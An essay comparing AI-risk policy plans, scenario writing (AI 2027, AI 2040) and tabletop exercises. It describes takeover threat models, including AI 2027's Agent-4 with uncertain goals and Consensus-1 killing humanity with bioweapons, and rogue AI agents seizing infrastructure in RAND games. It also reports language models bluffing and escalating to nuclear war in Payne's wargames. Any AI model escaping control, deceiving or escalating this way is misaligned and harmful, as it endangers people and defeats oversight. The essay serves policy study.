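A commenter, Akash, made a friendly version of this complaint about Hobbhahn's post. He thought it reasonable to assume that governments won't react in time, but pointed out that the assumption removes from "the plan" all the work that might make the US government more likely to react, or to do something useful if it did. Hobbhahn had written a plan for short timelines in which governments stay out and technical tools do nearly everything.

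Akash instead sketched a plan centred on government. People would show officials what dangerous AI systems can do, find the right experts to explain the risks to senior policymakers, and have those experts practise. Officials would get better at spotting emergencies. Somebody would draft proposals that a government could use if it suddenly became worried, including ways to verify that AI developers were following the rules. The trailing companies would also have a plan in case one competitor pulled far ahead.

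He also doubted that anyone could be confident governments wouldn't act. The release of ChatGPT had drawn the US government into AI more than many people had foreseen, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led quickly to the Patriot Act.

Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see somebody write that plan in more detail. Writing his own had helped him set priorities, and he thought that writing one that relied mainly on governance might do the same for people who work on policy.

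The answer was gracious but did not fill the gap. It makes sense for the head of a safety team to plan for government inaction, because she can't prevent it and would be foolish to depend on government help. But the same premise is close to useless for a ministry or a donor, because it assumes an answer to the question they most need to ask. And if everyone who plans for short timelines assumes that officials will do nothing, nobody will prepare the officials to act, which makes inaction more likely.

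In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the US government and military still help protect the leading AI project from intruders and hackers. He therefore assumes that the government will help secure the project but won't pass major new laws. This may be reasonable, since governments often find it easier to protect a project than to restrain it, but it is a substantial political forecast that a reader could easily mistake for a neutral starting point.

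Another thread under the post shows how tempting it can be to plan around a convenient premise. One commenter argued that if clever new methods matter more than huge computing resources, almost anybody might be able to train very powerful AI, and governments would have little hope of controlling it. He suggested that planners should mostly ignore such worlds, since little could be done in them. Another replied that he was about 80% sure the real world was like this, and he didn't want to give up on 80% of cases. He wanted ways to measure how closely the world fit this description, and different kinds of plans to suit it.

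### How much time can politics buy?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) planned for several assumptions about who will act. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they have the wrong goals. He ordered the plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do about the danger, and by how much time this gives for safety work. He calls this time "lead time", but "slack" is less confusing because the lead time of an action is something different.

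| Plan | Who is willing to act | Slack | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Safety work, then a quick and possibly rough handover to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than under C | Cheap precautions, research done by the AI, and preparation for a handover that is plausibly safe |
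| E | Almost nobody | Least of all | Efforts to create political will |

The "handover" is when people let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe. Hobbhahn's imagined company has three months, so it would be near the low end of Plan C's range. The developer in the specimen has eight weeks, just under Plan C's two-month minimum.

Each plan in the table allows fewer kinds of action than the one above it. Under Plan A, planners can consider five-year research projects and treaties verified by inspectors. Under Plan B, there is no time for five-year research, but a government could still spend a year or two on security that no company could afford. Under Plan C, a two-year project is useless unless somebody started it long before. Under Plan D, the people who care about the danger can't set the company's schedule or claim much of its computing power, so they have to choose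 precautions that their colleagues will tolerate.

(The group behind *AI 2027* later gave the name Plan A to AI 2040, a hopeful scenario that the blogger thezvi describes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.)

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one informed person's judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. Ten extra years would explain only part of the 68-percentage-point difference, because a world that can agree on Plan A also has more money, more inspectors and more cooperative companies than a world stuck with Plan E.

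He concluded that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. This conclusion depends on both how likely and how dangerous each situation is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's work would reduce the risk by ten percentage points in a situation that has a 5% chance of arising, and by four points in one that has a 40% chance. Work on the first situation would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 points, and work on the second by 1.6 points. Someone who considers government action more likely than Greenblatt does could use the same method and choose to work on Plan B.

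There is a deeper disagreement about how much slack improves the chance that AI systems end up with the goals their makers intended. Knowing the length of the deadline wouldn't settle it. People who favour a long, controlled slowdown tend to think that a serious effort over several years would probably work. Sceptics expect things to go badly by default even then, because they think most people keep avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. They expect the chance of success to stay low even with many years of slack, so they think moving from Plan C to Plan B would gain very little.

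### Safeguards that can go in quickly

All of these plans depend on an assumption about when the deadline falls or how much slack there is. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to rely less on such assumptions. They described themselves as highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, by which they meant AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

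Because the deadline may be short, Shah and colleagues require their approach to be "anytime", which means that their company can put its safeguards in place quickly if it needs them. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way developers already build AI. These measures are rougher but available sooner than some other approaches that might eventually offer stronger guarantees based on theory. Nobody knows whether those other approaches will be ready in time.

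The rule helps a company plan without knowing whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027 or 2037, because a safeguard that takes three weeks to install is in time for almost any deadline. But it favours quick safeguards over strong ones. If the quick safeguards turn out to be too weak, a company that followed the rule and did nothing else would have nothing better to install in 2037 than it had in 2027.

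Two further assumptions limit where the rule applies. Shah and colleagues think AI may automate AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next, which would leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and respond. They would therefore have AI systems do some of the safety work too. But they also assume that progress will be roughly continuous, without huge jumps in ability between systems, so that the company can test its safeguards on each new system and find flaws before they become dangerous. If AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to systems that could replace all human work, they would expect to have missed something important.

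AI systems would help more with some tasks than others. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that AI could greatly speed up projects short of people, such as testing, but would do less for projects short of computing power. It is also not obvious that AI would help two governments that distrust each other agree any faster.

The rule is also limited to what a developer can do alone. Shah and colleagues set aside harms that come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, because preventing them often requires new norms or institutions. They describe technical work as half of the picture and governance as the other half. A company can have a filter ready to switch on, but it can't have an international agreement ready unless others have already negotiated most of it.

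### The lead-time test

All of this can be tried on the 26-week specimen with some more invented figures. Suppose that the people in charge need four weeks to notice the danger and decide what to do. An action then survives if

lead time + 4 weeks ≤ 26 weeks.

Any measure with a lead time of more than 22 weeks arrives too late. An outside audit of the developer's safety tests that takes 10 weeks would be finished in week 14, well before the deadline. A verified agreement between the developer and its rival, with inspectors to check that both have stopped, might take 60 weeks. It would take effect in week 64, months after the crisis had ended.

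The four weeks of meetings are easy to forget but can matter a great deal. If the developer skipped them, it would lose only half of its advantage by waiting for the 30-week safeguard. The meetings delay the safeguard until week 34, when the rival arrives, so the developer loses the whole advantage.

The failed agreement is the most useful result because a planner can ask what takes up the 60 weeks. Perhaps 40 of them go to designing inspections, training inspectors and settling what counts as stopping, all of which people can do before a crisis. If they do, the lead time falls to 20 weeks and the agreement takes effect in week 24, two weeks before the deadline. Early preparation therefore makes room for an agreement in a plan that could otherwise include only the audit. A planner who crosses off every option that fails the first time will miss this, and if no options remain, she may consider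 drastic action when she should be considering preparation.

Hobbhahn gives a real example from security. Some of the protection that an AI company will want when it automates its own research probably takes a few years to develop but may not seem urgent before it's needed, so somebody has to start early. He thought companies probably couldn't put all of the strongest recommended measures in place within two or three years and would have to choose among them. A commenter thought he had given up too soon. If companies can't reach the highest level of security alone in that time, the commenter wrote, the next step is to ask how they could reach it anyway, perhaps with heavy government investment and help.

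Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply a similar idea to whole countries. They describe four broad ways AI development and the international response might go, and they want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, which argues for covering several possible futures before going deeply into one, calls their report the broadest published plan and says their preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", needs the fewest conditions to succeed. Building the switch is mostly preparation, because a government probably can't halt AI work in the middle of a crisis unless it already knows where the large data centres are and has the legal power to close them.

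Preparation can shorten the four weeks too. Hobbhahn wants a company's leaders to agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, and then to look for it. In the specimen, competent people interpret the worrying test results differently, and they could easily argue for two months. Even the prepared agreement would then fail, because eight weeks of argument and 20 weeks of work add up to 28 weeks.

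The arithmetic is simple, but the figures that go into it are often hard to estimate. One person who replied to Akash supported an international AI treaty and thought that, once governments and the public were alarmed, the United States and China could realistically conclude one in anywhere from a few weeks to a year. The specimen's limit of 22 weeks falls inside that range. A treaty concluded in a few weeks would be an excellent emergency measure, but one that took a year would come 30 weeks too late. When an estimate is that wide, a single verdict of pass or fail hides the uncertainty, so it is better to say which assumptions would make the treaty fast enough.

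Actions that would each meet the deadline alone can also miss it when combined. Suppose that the 10-week audit and a 14-week security review need the same dozen specialists. Done one after the other, they take 24 weeks, and with the four weeks for deciding they finish in week 28. The deadline is also missed if the rival refuses to sign the prepared agreement until it has seen the audit results, which pushes the finish to week 34. Even an action that meets the deadline may not be worth doing, because an audit can finish on time and find nothing, or find something that nobody has the authority to act on.

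The hardest part in practice is that nobody announces week 0. Preparation has to cut the agreement's 60-week lead time by at least 38 weeks before any alarm justifies the expense, and that work may go out of date if AI developers change how they train their models or where they keep their chips. Someone has to pay inspectors to practise before there is a treaty, and keep paying them even if no crisis comes.

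## How does writing out a scenario test a policy?

The lead-time sum counts the weeks an action takes but leaves out how other people will react to it. In the specimen, the prepared agreement takes effect in week 24, two weeks before the developer is due to reach its goal. But the developer will hear about the talks in week 4, which gives it time to rent more computing power and finish in week 23, a week before the inspectors arrive to stop it. A planner could demand a temporary freeze during the talks, but only if she notices this problem, and the sum doesn't reveal it.

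*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a more demanding exercise. This research group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants people who propose an AI policy to try writing a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. As they write, they keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. The developer that finishes in week 23 is following interests that the planner forgot to consider.

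### Faults that come out in the writing

Writing out a scenario can show that a proposal has little content. Democratic, multinational development of AGI sounds admirable, but an advocate who writes out its first year must decide which countries join, who votes, and what happens when a country loses a vote and ignores the result. The group calls a proposal an "applause light" if it only appeals to values nobody objects to.

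Other proposals stop just before the difficult part, such as the common American strategy of trying to reach AGI before China. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what America would then do with a lead of perhaps a year. It could hack Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to ban them, bomb the mainland, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Anyone who can't say which of these they want hasn't explained why winning would help.

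The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining, a common government response to automation, is a bad proposal because AI can also take the jobs that people retrain for. The group asks what happens after AI automates all office work. The displaced workers might move to manual trades, or to jobs where customers want a human being. The writer then has to work out whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon automated researchers will produce robots that can do the manual ones.

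That conclusion depends heavily on when the robots arrive. If they take 15 years, a 50-year-old accountant who retrains as an electrician can work until she is 65, and the course is worth the money. Writing out the scenario shows which forecast the policy depends on, but someone still has to make that forecast.

The question about equilibrium helps writers notice when people in a scenario behave too conveniently. Two countries that were racing until they signed an agreement will probably look for ways to cheat on it. A reader of the group's post objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television over AI, the reader argued, nobody's incentives would change much but American policy would. The group had partly allowed for this in a footnote, accepting that people may act against their interests as long as the scenario explains why.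 Wounded pride would presumably count as a reason, although it is hard to predict whose pride will matter and when.

### OpenBrain's two-month lead

The group tests liability law against a crisis from its own earlier work. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of about 50 pages, much of it told month by month. Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021 but lost his nerve and stopped at 2026. He told Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that at each point he and his co-authors wrote down what they thought most likely to happen next. They offered the result as a forecast, though the AI Futures Project described them as "highly uncertain" when announcing it.

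The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By 2027 its system Agent-4 is making that research 50 times faster, but the company can't tell whether Agent-4 has the goals its makers intended. DeepCent is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4, but shutting Agent-4 down would cripple its research and give up the lead.

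The story splits here into two endings. In one, America cares too much about beating China to stop, and an AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, America slows down so that people can understand the next system's reasoning, and humanity survives. Even this ending is fairly grim. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as an irreversible concentration of power in their introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

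If the scenario included a law making AI developers pay for the harm they cause, it might have prevented some risky public releases earlier on. But OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company, and if Agent-4 takes over, there may be no courts left to enforce the law. The group worries that many people recommend liability even though they have roughly this crisis in mind.

A defender of liability has several fair answers, and the group accepts two. She may be worried mainly about people who misuse AI, in which case the courts survive and can make OpenBrain pay. Or she may have meant liability only to reduce one part of the danger alongside other measures, not to settle a race with China. The group suggests testing a modest policy like this by adding it to the future one already expects. If it changes nothing there, its supporter should find a scenario in which it does, then ask how likely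 that scenario is and how much she had to change the original to get it.

She could also object that the test starts too late. A law passed in 2026 would have had months to work before the crisis. Insurers might have refused to cover OpenBrain without outside tests, and those tests might have revealed something about Agent-4's goals. Adding the law to a finished story, with most of the earlier events unchanged, leaves out these effects. Her case has limits too, since American courts would have little power over DeepCent, and no company can pay damages greater than its assets.

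### An optimistic sequel

thezvi reports a common criticism of *AI 2027*, that it never said what anyone should do, and compares its better ending to a desperate last-second pass in American football. The group's answer came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a recommendation and makes no claim to be a prediction. It starts from the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at everything, would otherwise arrive in 2030. In the story, governments delay it until 2040. Ryan Greenblatt, whose own Plans A to D ranked situations by political will, is one of its six authors.

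Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America has unusual foresight and makes only good decisions. Everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them.

AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and whoever wins offers China a deal. The two countries prevent runaway AI self-improvement and make AI research public. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones into data centres that the other can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers use these systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make stronger ones safe. By then AI has taken most jobs, and Americans live on a "citizen's dividend" funded by the enormous economic growth.

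The question about equilibrium shaped some details of the deal. China signs partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The group assumes that China will cheat as much as it can, and estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to become dangerous. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose in roughly that time, which is one reason the story doesn't continue the pause for a century.

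### The step that wasn't there

While drafting the story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then it realised that a robust agreement would need ways for each country to check the other's data centres, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. The group went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop the technology, calling it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. According to the AI Futures Project, the discovery also changed which policies the group wanted governments to pursue now.

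Alexander puts the verification technology one to two years away. In the specimen, an action can take at most 22 weeks once the people in charge decide on it. Work on the technology would therefore have to begin 30 to 82 weeks before that decision.

A planner with a list of lead times could have reached the same result, but only if her list included verification. Someone writing the scene in which two governments sign an agreement has to say what each will do the next morning, which makes it obvious that neither can see inside the other's buildings. The story is good evidence that writing a scenario can expose such a problem, but weaker evidence that it works better than other methods, because it is one group's account of its own drafting and there was no comparison group using a checklist.

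In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret a gap in the finished scenario, in which almost nothing important happens inside America before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to get first and would make the deal more likely. Rodriguez and Cox give another of his reasons, which is that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America would also slow China.

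### Defenders who stand still

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions whether the victims in *AI 2027* would have failed to adapt to the technology around them. In the fatal ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, lets them infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Yet the scenario's own charts show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin finds it implausible that a world capable of this would still have such poor defences against disease.

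He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a general boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. An imperfect defence could also be useful, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

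Buterin concedes that many of these measures would be unrealistic in today's world on a short timeline. But he argues that in the world of *AI 2027*, if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

His argument is weakest on who controls the equipment. He acknowledges that the defences work only if Consensus-1 doesn't already run local security everywhere, can't hack everything at once, and can't persuade people to stop defending themselves. Consensus-1 may well own the factory that makes the filters, since it ends up controlling the world in the story.

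Buterin's objection still matters for policy because it draws attention to the years before that happens. Readers who accept the story will put all their effort into making the leading AI benevolent. Buterin also wants to slow AI down and improve its behaviour, but he would spread defensive technology widely and keep any one system from getting so far ahead. If he is right, helping a well-meaning company win the race may increase the danger.

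### A wish list

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten called Plan A a "wish-list" and a "work of fantasy" because America makes only good decisions in it. Alexander had called it a wish list himself. The complaint still has some force, because the story's rules exempt one country from the question that the group thinks everyone should ask.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned the story's account of the 2028 election, in which AI is the biggest issue and the candidates compete with increasingly dramatic ideas. The reader wondered why no candidate promises to take over the AI companies, given that the companies are unpopular, a president already has some of the legal powers, and the simplest promise tends to win. If that is right, the private companies that Plan A relies on may no longer be private by the time the deal begins.

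The group argues that a plan doesn't have to be likely to happen to be worth recommending. It puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He still thinks it is worth recommending a good course of action to people who will probably ignore it. Alexander recalls him describing the plan as a floor for judging other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is better than Plan A.

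This is a reasonable defence of publishing the plan, but a government considering carrying it out also needs to know what happens if it manages only half. Greenblatt thinks a partial or clumsy version would still do good, because verification and openness would achieve a lot by themselves. A deal that starts well and then collapses is a harder case.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson examined that case in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it from. The deal holds back software progress from about 2030 while the world keeps adding chips. If the deal failed, the extra chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

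In the figures Davidson takes from the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and 625 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

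A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* didn't believe the arithmetic, because some steps take time no matter how many chips there are. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, two weeks leaves room for only two rounds of trial and error, which makes the 14-hour figure very hard to believe. But Davidson's worry still holds if the speed-up is much smaller, since even a tenfold speed-up would leave governments about five weeks instead of a year.

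Davidson had raised the problem when he read a draft, and the plan includes a solution called mutually assured compute destruction. America puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's data centres, which leaves everyone with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

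Davidson doubts that anyone could detect cheating quickly enough, or destroy the chips before the cheating country had copied its best systems elsewhere. His main worry is that the injured country wouldn't want to destroy them. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear strike, but here it would deter China from punishing an American violation, because America would destroy China's data centres in return. China would also have to wreck the chip factories and robots that could replace what it had destroyed, and by then these make up most of the physical economy. The plan therefore requires China to act against strong immediate interests, even though China is supposed to follow its interests throughout.

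Davidson would instead begin by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. If that proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips later, whereas few would agree to demolish data centres they had already built. He admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Extra computing power also has safety benefits, because it lets companies use large models that reason in readable language, when they might otherwise use smaller models that don't.

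The tinder matters more when the danger without a deal is lower. If extinction is 99% likely anyway, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10% and there would have been no explosion without the deal, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal. Davidson doesn't claim to know which approach is safer, and he supports the basic idea of slowing down.

He also worries that the deal would strengthen China by publishing research methods and bringing it nearly level with America in chips. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this would make the deal hard to get signed, even if inspections were perfect. The terms that would attract China are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

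### What a detailed story costs

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of writing scenarios. Like a novel, a scenario doesn't state probabilities, so readers struggle to tell a confident claim from a guess, or an essential detail from a passing one. It also takes much longer to read than a list of principles. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one reader wondered who such scenarios were for, since ordinary politicians would find much of this one too strange. Another guessed that the politicians' staff would read it.

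Writers can also become too confident, partly because events that are easy to imagine tend to seem likelier. The group recommends outside reviewers to counter this. It thinks the biggest risk may be that people fixate on a single story. It therefore wants several scenarios with different starting points, and policies that would work in many of them. Some readers of Plan A wanted a version in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls. One of them, a sceptic, said he would support some kind of international agreement once AI had pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%. A policy with triggers like these imposes little burden if progress is slow, but in a very fast crisis the figures might arrive too late.

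Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, dislikes the scenario format. He says it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. He also says that scenarios blur description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that the detail can make the story seem more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replied that coherence had been difficult to achieve. It had often written up an idea that seemed good, then found that it clashed with another part of the plan. It compared Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which events soon overtook but which the Allies could not have done without. It wished it had done better at separating "is" from "ought".

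Krier is right that a consistent story can still be one-sided, because its author chose the premises. The group's reply shows only that the story must be consistent given those premises. Critics can correct for this by changing a premise and checking whether the plan still works, as Davidson did when he let the deal fail in 2033.

The group compares a plausible story in which a policy works to the blueprint, costs and structural calculations that a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably insist on seeing these without promising to accept the bid. Similarly, the group doesn't claim that such a story is enough to show that a policy is good.

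Comparing policies through written scenarios requires similar detail for each one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes short sketches of alternatives to Plan A, such as Plan S, which would shut down the development of more advanced AI. One co-author said in a forum discussion that Plan S might even be better than Plan A, but that the sketches were less detailed and had no definite ending. Critics can attack Plan A's data centres in Mongolia because the scenario specifies where they go, but they can't examine Plan S as closely until someone writes it out.

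## What happens when people play out an AI crisis?

*AI 2040* has six authors, who decide both what America offers and how China replies. However hard they try to be fair to China, it can only do things that at least one of them has thought of. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the roles and have to respond without knowing what will happen next. Governments have long rehearsed nuclear wars and pandemics this way, and in 2025 and 2026 RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, ran dozens of games about AI.

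### Two hours, two turns

Most of these games belong to the "Day After AGI" series. One of them is Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). Ten to 16 people, with no preparation, spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one department but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's, which makes it a kind of nearcast.

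An expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss their aims and the options their staff have prepared, and agree on what to recommend to the president.

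The second turn begins a week later in the story, with another briefing. The players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that act on their own, and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players have to advise the president again.

The facilitator then asks participants to look back at their first decisions in light of what they learned later. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what people could have done beforehand to prevent or soften it. Notetakers record the whole discussion, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs.

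RAND's players act out two meetings and skip the week between them, which mostly avoids the problem of compressing weeks of events into an afternoon. An hour or so is a believable length for an emergency meeting. But during the skipped week, real staff would make phone calls, check facts and discover that some of the recommended actions were impossible.

### What other people bring

A lone writer can give a character only the concerns the writer has thought of. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups chose to discuss the public, including what frightened people might do to protect themselves from the machines. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles, since the attackers might already control the software. Two groups discussed how this would work in practice and raised concerns about security and civil rights. One very thorough author could have thought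 of all this, but a group of people from different departments is much more likely to.

Players can cause bigger surprises when they compete. In Intelligence Rising, an older game about the race to build powerful AI, typically four teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games over four years. They found that races made the game world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also describe talks that failed in the endgame, when players were short of time.

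Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported two other recurring outcomes. The companies usually ended up racing, and often talked to governments about safety while giving it a low priority in their own work. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. A planner whose scenario included a treaty could learn a lot from a game in which the other team refused to sign and bombed a data centre.

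*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game RAND built about relations between countries. Players lead nations through the arrival of AGI while also coping with economic, military and cultural problems. The game is about how national leaders might behave as AGI develops and spreads, whereas the "Day After" games concentrate on a single crisis.

### What they couldn't do in time

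All four Robot Insurgency groups discussed who had carried out the attack, because the right response depended on the answer. If it was China, the players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI system had escaped human control, they needed China's help at once to lock down computer networks. America could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

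The players also wanted to switch off the dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies run many of these systems, and some of the robots come from abroad, so the government would need help from many firms at short notice. A president can order a shutdown in minutes, but carrying it out takes much longer if nobody has a list of the machines to switch off. The players asked for such a list, along with backup systems, secure communications and a response plan written before the crisis.

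European officials had trouble at an earlier stage. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model with few safeguards appeared. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

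Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem. Acting against FlowGPT would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance, as Hobbhahn does for company leaders.

Slow decisions were also a problem in a very different kind of crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China uses online propaganda to stir up American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart, and they struggled to identify who was responsible and choose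 a response in time for it to be useful. The report recommends faster ways to identify attackers, clearer legal authority, and partnerships with AI companies before a crisis.

The deadline was vaguer in RAND's games about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers much faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. The report therefore recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect when job losses cross a set threshold. It gives less guidance on the rivalry with China, where players saw danger both in speeding up AI and in slowing it down. The Societal Warfare report recommends retraining as a way to keep the public's trust. A government could reasonably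 adopt both emergency spending powers and retraining, but it shouldn't expect retraining to work quickly.

RAND also has a report on loss of control, based on 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026. The games used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and European Energy. Players had to suggest immediate and longer-term responses to a future in which AI has advanced faster than governance. Another of the scenarios, Business and Civil Society, also appears in the economic report, and the dates overlap. Some games are therefore probably counted in both reports, which would put the combined total below 52.

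### Nuclear games against the clock

Players who hear the same briefing may disagree about the deadline. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

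This suggests that believing a deadline is short changes what people are willing to do. It doesn't show how much of the change the deadline causes, because the same players also disagreed about what AGI would make possible. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing games with and without a deadline, but the players were AI models.

Payne, who works at King's College London, had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public statement of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the statement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a stated deadline. The other nine had none, but stopped after 40 turns.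 The results below leave out three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It was usually restrained without one, using nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games, but it used them in every game with one. Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 at all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2's median peak score per game rose from 175 to 900. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign shortly before time ran out. One of the random accidents built into the rules turned the campaign into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing as a reason to expect a conventional attack.

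Payne's list of actions included eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes became less violent. A designer can't get this sort of result by writing both sides' moves himself.

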